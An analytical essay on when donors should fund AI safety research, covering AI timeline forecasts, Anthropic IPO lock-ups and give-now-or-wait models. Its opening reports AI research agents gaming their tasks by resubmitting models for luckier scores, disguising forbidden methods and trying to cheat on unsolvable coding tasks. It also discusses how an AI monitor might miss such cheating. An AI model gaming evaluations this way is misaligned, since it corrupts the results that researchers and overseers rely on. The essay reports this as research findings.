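There is some reason to distrust the agents. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Mostly the agents resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, but some tried to disguise a forbidden method. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts. The true rate of cheating could be higher, because the monitor was itself a copy of Claude. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, since the agents still tend to reveal their intentions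 in their written reasoning, though future models may not.

Cheating may also increase on harder tasks. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, cite a test in which an earlier Claude model tried to cheat on 45% of coding tasks that had no valid solution. But they worry most about agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that survive will tend to be ones people don't notice. Agents also make mistakes that a human reviewer might not think to look for. For example, an agent might save an experiment under a file name that reveals it is a test for scheming, and the model being tested could then behave well because of the name.

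More research doesn't help much if all of it shares a mistake. If ten studies of a dangerous model each have a one in five chance of wrongly finding it safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in 10 million. If all ten rely on the same faulty assumption, that chance is still one in five. Copies of one AI model have the same training, so they are more likely than separate human teams to share an assumption. A donor who funds ten studies by such copies might get little more evidence than from one.

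Bowkis and colleagues wrote this warning at the UK AI Security Institute. They want better ways to train and supervise agents on work that people find hard to judge, and they do not argue against using AI systems for research. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, is now at Resolution, which plans to use AI systems for much of its research.

### Whether safety or capability gains more

As Resolution suggested in its plan, agents that are good at safety research would make money that arrives late more useful. Computing budgets would matter more too. But companies can use the same agents to build more capable models, and they have many more chips to run them on.

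Suppose a safety problem needs four years of research and dangerous models are three years away. AI then doubles the speed of both. The research takes two years and the models arrive in 18 months, so the safety work is still six months late. To finish on time, it would have to go about 2.7 times as fast as it did originally. If one of the four years is human checking that AI can't shorten, the rest of the work would have to go six times as fast.

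Capability research probably has the advantage here, because its results are easier to measure. Kirgis and colleagues list several tasks on which agents have already beaten human experts, including training small language models faster. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could try many ideas because each needed only half an hour of training, but some dangerous behaviour may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each trial took two days, the same five agents would need 60 days for 150 trials and 96 times as much chip time. A donor's computing budget would then start to make a real difference.

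The best counterargument is that progress on much useful safety work can be measured with a score. If agents can find fixes for known failures at $960 a time, human researchers can spend their time on problems that have no such score. This could speed up safety research as a whole even if agents never learn to choose good questions.

Neither side has the evidence to settle this yet. Researchers could apply the method that Kirgis and colleagues used to 20 unpublished safety papers and 20 unpublished capabilities papers, and repeat the test with each new generation of models. If the capability scores rose faster, the same labour would be widening the gap between safety and capabilities. AI companies could measure this more directly by recording, separately for their safety and capability teams, how many hours of human checking each agent-made result needs before anyone relies on it.

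The worry about hidden mistakes is cheaper to test. Researchers could plant known errors in safety studies, some written by people and some by agents, and ask experienced reviewers to find them. If reviewers caught most of the errors in both, donors could reasonably spend much more on computing power. If they missed far more of the agents' errors, donors would do more good by spending the next million dollars on reviewers instead.

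## Whether the money can do its work in time

Even with unlimited money for chips, the study at the hypothetical Chicago lab would take ten months. Whether that is fast enough depends on when AI reaches the level the study addresses. Published forecasts range from 2027 to 2050, partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they are forecasting different things.

### What each forecast predicts

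The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project. Its main milestone is the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Daniel Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance of reaching this milestone by mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland by mid-2030. Three months earlier they had said late 2029 and early 2032. They moved their dates mainly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected.

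In August, the AI Futures Project reported that its forecasts had moved slightly earlier, and added a new method based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's best guess is that AI already makes them twice as fast, a gain of 100%. He assumes that this gain doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder arrives when programmers work 20 times as fast, a gain of 1,900%. That takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which would put its arrival around May 2028.

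That date depends heavily on how much AI speeds up programmers at the start, which nobody knows well. A METR study found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey, Anthropic's employees estimated the speedup at four times. With everything else unchanged, starting from 1.2 moves the date to spring 2029, and starting from four moves it to autumn 2027.

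The group also extrapolates from METR's time horizons and from AI companies' revenue, and all three methods give similar dates. Kokotajlo is somewhat more confident because they agree. The agreement is weak evidence, however, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have been biased towards numbers that confirmed their views.

A fourth check compares real events with *AI 2027*, a scenario the group published in 2025. If events continue at 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027; at 60%, it arrives in early 2028. Brendan Halstead, a third member of the group, puts the chance of an Automated Coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The model's estimates were 70% and nearly 90%, which he thought too confident.

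All the August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible. The dates would be later if governments or companies slowed development.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but companies often miss such targets.

Members of the public make forecasts on the website Metaculus. In late July 2026, its forecasters expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. The second standard is harder to meet, partly because the system must also be able to assemble a model car.

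The latest date comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), in which the median expert expected AGI in 2050. Its definition of AGI is demanding, requiring the AI to outdo a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel thought 80% likely. The forecast therefore implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, rather than the 50% a median date would normally mean. However, the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

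### One donation from an Anthropic employee

Suppose an engineer at Anthropic owns 50,000 shares, worth $4.15 million at the listing price, and wants to give more than half of them to AI safety research. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, employees could sell 10% of their shares on listing day and can sell another 35% after the company's first quarterly results, early in 2027. The remaining 55% is consistent with WFTV's report that many employees can sell the bulk of their shares in the spring.

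The spring date comes from the lock-up. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, which describes the preliminary prospectus, lists about two dozen dates on which insiders may sell more shares. The largest release, up to three billion shares, comes on the second trading day after Anthropic reports its results for the first quarter of 2027 or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever is sooner. Counting from 18 November 2026, when Anthropic priced the offering, the 180th day is 17 May 2027.

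The co-founders may transfer up to 29% of their shares from the spring date, but the rest stay locked until Anthropic reports its third-quarter results or until 18 November 2027, whichever comes first.

The engineer may also have to wait to sell her shares. After the first two opportunities to sell, employees must set the number of shares, the price and the date of a sale in advance, during a five-day period around each set of quarterly results. Many must then wait 60 days. If she misses the period in spring, she might not have cash until October. These rules apply to sales, so she may be able to avoid the wait by giving the shares themselves to a donor-advised fund.

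The table shows how long her remaining 27,500 shares, worth about $2.3 million at the listing price, could take to fund a finished study in two illustrative cases. The fast case uses Coefficient Giving's 12-day approval for Tsimerman's institute and its 22-day median payment time for American nonprofits. The slow case uses a six-month investigation and the 76-day median payment time for a university abroad.

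| Stage | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-up ends | 17 May 2027 | 17 May 2027 |
| Donor chooses where to give | June 2027 (1 month) | November 2028 (18 months) |
| Funder approves the grant | June 2027 (12 days) | May 2029 (6 months) |
| Lab receives the money | July 2027 (22 days) | August 2029 (76 days) |
| New researcher starts | December 2027 (5 months) | June 2030 (10 months) |
| Researcher finishes the study | September 2028 (9 months) | December 2031 (18 months) |

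In the fast case, hiring and research take up 14 of the 16 months after the lock-up ends, so quicker paperwork would barely help. In the slow case, the donor's decision takes 18 months, a third of the delay. A decision could easily take that long. The director of Wild Animal Initiative told the Associated Press that anyone who can find a future billionaire's phone number will be "knocking down their door". Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, a company that provides donor-advised funds to Anthropic's staff, expects people in AI to give sooner than earlier generations did. But donors who give to a fund like his still have to decide which lab gets the money.

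The engineer could use the lock-up to make that choice. If a funder finished its investigation by May, the lab would receive the money in early June and the study would end in August 2028, six weeks sooner than in the fast case. She would save more time if another donor with cash guaranteed the new researcher's salary. The lab could then hire during the lock-up, and a researcher who started in May could finish by February 2028. The guarantor would have to pay if Anthropic's shares fell or the engineer changed her mind.

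Anthropic employees gave away some of their shares before the lock-up began. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* reported that the company had recorded a $2 billion expense to match shares that employees gave to charity in August. Because Anthropic adds between one and three shares for each one given, the employees' own gifts must have been worth between about $0.7 billion and $2 billion. Employees had also been able to sell shares for cash in April. How soon this money is used depends mostly on when the donors, or the advisers to their funds, decide where to give it.

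### Both cases against the forecasts

The next table compares the two finishing dates with each forecast.

| Forecast | Date | Fast case, September 2028 | Slow case, December 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder, at 75% of *AI 2027*'s pace | mid-2027 | over a year late | over four years late |
| OpenAI's automated researcher | March 2028 | six months late | nearly four years late |
| Automated Coder, Kokotajlo in April | mid-2028 | about three months late | over three years late |
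| Metaculus, weakly general AI | August 2028 | one month late | over three years late |
| Automated Coder, Lifland in April | mid-2030 | nearly two years early | nearly a year and a half late |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | October 2032 | four years early | ten months early |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | 2050 | over 20 years early | about 18 years early |

A company still has to use the result. If that takes three months in the fast case and a year in the slow case, the slow case also ends after the second Metaculus date.

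A median is a poor deadline, though, because the forecaster thinks there is an even chance that AI arrives later. Halstead's spread is more useful. He gives at least a 40% chance that the Automated Coder won't exist when the fast study ends, and a 20% to 40% chance that it won't exist when the slow one ends. Cutting more than three years from the delay therefore makes a real difference, though it doesn't make success certain. A reduction of a few weeks matters very little, especially as Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved their forecasts by about a year and a half within a quarter.

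Research can still be useful after an Automated Coder appears, until people can no longer correct AI systems. None of these forecasts gives a date for that. The AI Futures Project treats AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks as a separate, later milestone. The gap between the two milestones could be short, however, and a method that the lab tested on 2027 models may not work on later ones.

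A modest slowdown could also help the fast case. Lifland thinks Amodei's proposed waiting period would gain two months, which is most of the gap between the fast case and Kokotajlo's April date.

Money that donors can already spend produces research sooner. If a funder with cash first spoke to the Chicago lab on 1 December 2026 and everything went as quickly as in the fast case, the study would end in early March 2028. That is the month of OpenAI's target, and more than six months before the engineer's donation would produce anything. If the short forecasts are right, most of the research that arrives in time will come from money that is already available.

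### A dollar now or a dollar next year

Donors with cash still have to decide whether to spend it. A simple rule compares a dollar given today with a dollar kept for one year:

value of a dollar kept = (1 + return) × (chance that the decisive period has not passed) × (next year's usefulness per dollar ÷ this year's)

The decisive period is the time in which research can still change how AI turns out. The donor should wait a year if the answer is above 1 and give now if it is below 1.

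| Return | Risk that the period passes within the year | Change in usefulness | Value of a dollar kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 3% | none | 1.04 |
| 7% | 20% | none | 0.86 |
| 7% | 3% | down 30%, because new donors arrive | 0.73 |
| 50%, on AI shares | 20% | none | 1.20 |

If investments return 7% a year and a dollar stays equally useful, giving now and waiting break even when the decisive period has about a 6.5% chance of ending each year. At that rate, it has an even chance of ending within ten years. So a donor whose median date for its end is less than ten years away should give now, and one who expects it to last longer should keep the money invested.

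The forecasts fall on both sides of that line. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel implies a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, or about 2% a year, which makes a dollar kept worth $1.05. Metaculus's date for the first general AI system implies about 11% a year, which makes it worth $0.96. Halstead's 60% chance by January 2030 implies about 24% a year, which makes it worth $0.82. These figures assume that the chance is the same every year and that the decisive period ends when the AI arrives. If people can still correct AI systems for a few years afterwards, the decisive period is less likely to end in the next year or two.

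The last row of the table probably overstates the benefit of waiting. It treats the return on AI shares and the risk as independent, but both should be high if AI advances quickly. Suppose there is a 20% chance of very fast progress, in which the shares gain 150% and the decisive period passes within the year. Otherwise they gain 25%. The average return is still 50%, but most of it comes in the case where the donor can no longer use it. Only the other case counts, so the expected value of waiting is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.00, which is no gain at all rather than the apparent 20%.

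A 50% return is also a lot to hope for from a newly listed company. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* cited an investment strategist who found that the year's ten largest American listings had lost 23.1% on average by 18 November. At that return and a 3% risk, a dollar kept would be worth 75 cents.

### How the advice changed as timelines shortened

For more than a decade, people have argued about when to spend money on AI safety. They have mostly agreed on what matters, and much of the change in their advice comes from changes in how soon they expected advanced AI.

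Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) compared the reasons for working early and for waiting. The main reason to wait is what he called nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see which work will help, and someone who spends a decade on the wrong part of the problem has wasted much of that decade. Ord's reasons to start early were that changing direction is easier then, that new skills and new recruits are useful for longer, and that some research has to happen in stages, each depending on the last, though he was least sure how many years this required.

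He concluded that direct research should mostly wait while people built up the field. Research done at the time might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work that helped the field grow might have ten times the value. He used surveys that put human-level AI at 2040 or 2050, at least 25 years away. With median forecasts around 2028 or 2030, the same reasoning favours direct research, since researchers can now study models that misbehave. A programme to interest undergraduates in the subject would produce results too late.

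Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, explained why early scenarios deserve more work than their probability suggests. If nobody knows how hard a problem is, the first researchers have a better chance of solving it than later ones who join a crowd. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on safety by then, so each of them counts for more. He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away, using median guesses from a few researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute:

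0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

The researchers thought AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive early as late. They judged that current safety work would be about 1.5 times as relevant if AI came early, and that safety would receive ten times as much work in total if it came late. By these estimates, extra work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable as extra work aimed at late AI.

That calculation ignores the way work today attracts more workers later. When Cotton-Barratt assumed that it did so strongly, he had to compare the work people had already done on each scenario. The median guess was three times as much for late AI:

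0.22 × 3 = 0.66

Work aimed at late AI now came out about 50% more valuable. Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The guesses also varied widely. Those for how much more work safety would receive if AI came late ranged from 1.4 to 30 times.

His early period ends in 2035, and both Metaculus dates now fall within it. If early and late arrival are equally likely and the other guesses still hold, the two models give 15 and 3, so work on early AI comes out ahead in both. Even in the second model, it comes out ahead whenever early arrival has more than 25% of the probability.

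Philip Trammell's case for patience leads to the opposite conclusion for donors with a long horizon. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) summarises this line of research as recommending that a donor who cares about the future almost as much as the present invest now to spend more later. Compound interest makes this attractive when the decisive period is unlikely to pass before the money is spent. A dollar that earns 7% a year from 2026 to 2050 grows to about $5. If the decisive period has a 3% chance of passing each year, that dollar is worth $2.44 in expectation. If the chance is 20% a year, it is worth about two cents. Patience seems right for problems that will still exist in 2050, but it is a very bad plan for donors who accept the shorter AI forecasts.

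Cook and Corlouer built a model specifically for AI safety. In it, a single funder controls all the money and divides it each year between research, influence over AI developers, and savings. As research and influence grow, the chance that AGI goes well rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The model calculates which spending plan gives the best chance overall.

In Cook and Corlouer's model, the best plan was usually to spend between 5% and 35% of the funder's capital each year in the 2020s. With a median AGI arrival date of 2040 and a problem of medium difficulty, the best rate was about 12%. With a median of 2030, it was 25% to 35%. At the time, Cook and Corlouer thought the AI safety community was spending at most 3%.

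For a rough comparison, Moskovitz and Tuna had about $21 billion in late 2025. If they intend half of it for AI, the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026 is about 10% of that half. This is close to the model's spending rate for a median forecast of 2040, but less than half its rate for 2030. A funder who thinks transformative AI is a few years away would have to spend much faster to follow the model.

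The model's precise percentages aren't very reliable, because Cook and Corlouer guessed most of its inputs and treated many of them as constant over time. Its assumption of a single funder is also far from realistic. But the direction of the result is sensible, and in the model the choice of spending plan mattered most when AGI was near. Compared with a plan that spent 4% a year, the best plan raised the chance of success by 39% in relative terms for a median AGI date of 2030 and medium difficulty, and by only 12% for a median of 2050.

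By December 2025, the expected influx of Anthropic money had added another reason to give early. Transformer reported Jeff Kaufman's argument that if your favourite charities will receive a lot of money next year, your dollar is worth more this year. If a dollar's usefulness is inversely proportional to the total given, a 43% increase in other people's giving cuts it by 30%, as in the third row of the table above. If giving doubles, a dollar kept for a year at a 7% return and a 3% risk is worth only 0.52 of a dollar given now.

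Kaufman was right that more money was coming, though most of it didn't come from Anthropic. The 13 funders in Manifund's list expected to give 3.3 times as much in 2026 as in 2025, with the largest part of the increase coming from Coefficient Giving. On the same assumption about usefulness, a dollar that an ordinary donor kept and invested at 7% was worth about 0.33. This figure leaves out the risk because the year has nearly passed.

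An Anthropic employee would have reached the opposite conclusion. According to Protos' figures, investors paid $14.10 a share in September 2025, and the listing price in November 2026 was $83, almost six times as much. Even after allowing for the fall in the usefulness of donations, a share kept until the listing was worth about 1.8 times as much as one given at the start. Nobody could have counted on such a gain, and few people expect the shares to rise sixfold again from a valuation of $1.5 trillion. But the gain shows why employees who had seen their shares multiply might ignore advice that was good for everyone else.

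Kaufman's argument is weaker if the new donors give slowly. If most of the Anthropic money takes as long to arrive as in the slow case, funding may not rise much in 2027, and a dollar kept until then would lose little of its usefulness. The new money could also make later gifts more useful by paying for organisations and managers that the field lacks today. Building up charities before new donors arrive, as Coefficient Giving does, makes sense whether those donors give quickly or slowly.

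### The case for reserves

The best argument for holding some money back is that donors will know more later. AI safety funders have been wrong about important things. Open Philanthropy, for example, was slow to notice that better models had made technical research more worthwhile, and a donor who had kept money until that became clear could have spent it better. At a 7% return and a 20% yearly risk, waiting is better if a dollar spent next year is at least 17% more useful than one spent this year. That is plausible, because AI agents might make experiments much cheaper, or a new result might show that one line of research is hopeless.

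However, much of that knowledge comes from spending. Donors would not know in 2028 whether Resolution's approach works if everybody had waited for the answer before funding it. Ord made the same exception in 2014 for some early research into whether the risk was real and which parts of it mattered. So it makes sense for donors to keep back part of their money while other grants produce evidence, but not for all of them to wait.

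A reserve would also be useful in a crisis. Cook and Corlouer included a "fire alarm" in their model, a moment when the funder learns that AGI is close and can spend its remaining money on last-minute work. The model's measure of success rose by 36% compared with no alarm when the funder could spend 10% of its money over six months after the alarm, and by 56% when it could spend 20% over a year. Yet under the best plan the funder also spent more in the years before the alarm, which Cook and Corlouer found somewhat surprising.

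One likely reason is that a donor who saves everything for an emergency may find nobody to give it to. On the fast timetable, a funder could get cash to an existing team 34 days after the first conversation, but a new researcher would need another five months to start. Redwood could investigate the Hugging Face attack so soon only because the organization already existed. In a crisis, money could still quickly pay for computing power, more hours from experienced people, or the salaries of researchers who had just left an AI company.

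Funders who hold money in reserve for a crisis also have to recognise one when it happens. Some people took the Hugging Face attack as a sign that AI had reached a dangerous stage, while others kept building data centres. Funders could agree in advance on events that would release the reserve, such as an AI company closing its safety team or an agent escaping its developer's control for more than a week. They would still miss some crises but would spend less time arguing during the ones they had foreseen.

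A small reserve is fairly cheap. At a 7% return and a 20% yearly risk, a dollar held for a year loses about 14% of its value, so a donor who holds back a fifth of her money gives up about 3% of the total value. The reserve breaks even if, for example, there is a one in ten chance each year of a crisis in which a dollar is about 2.7 times as useful as usual. That seems plausible after the summer of 2026. But each additional dollar in the reserve is less likely to be well used in an emergency, so this is a reason to hold back a fifth of the money, not four-fifths.

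The lock-up has also created a large, unplanned reserve. The co-founders can't transfer most of their shares before late 2027, whatever they think about timelines. Other donors can therefore spend more of their own money now, knowing that more may follow. But those shares couldn't be used in a crisis in February 2027, and they might fall in value just when the money was needed. The nearly $2 billion in cash that the co-founders received from the offering is available now and wouldn't fall with the share price. A tenth of it, less tax, would keep several groups the size of Redwood running for a year.
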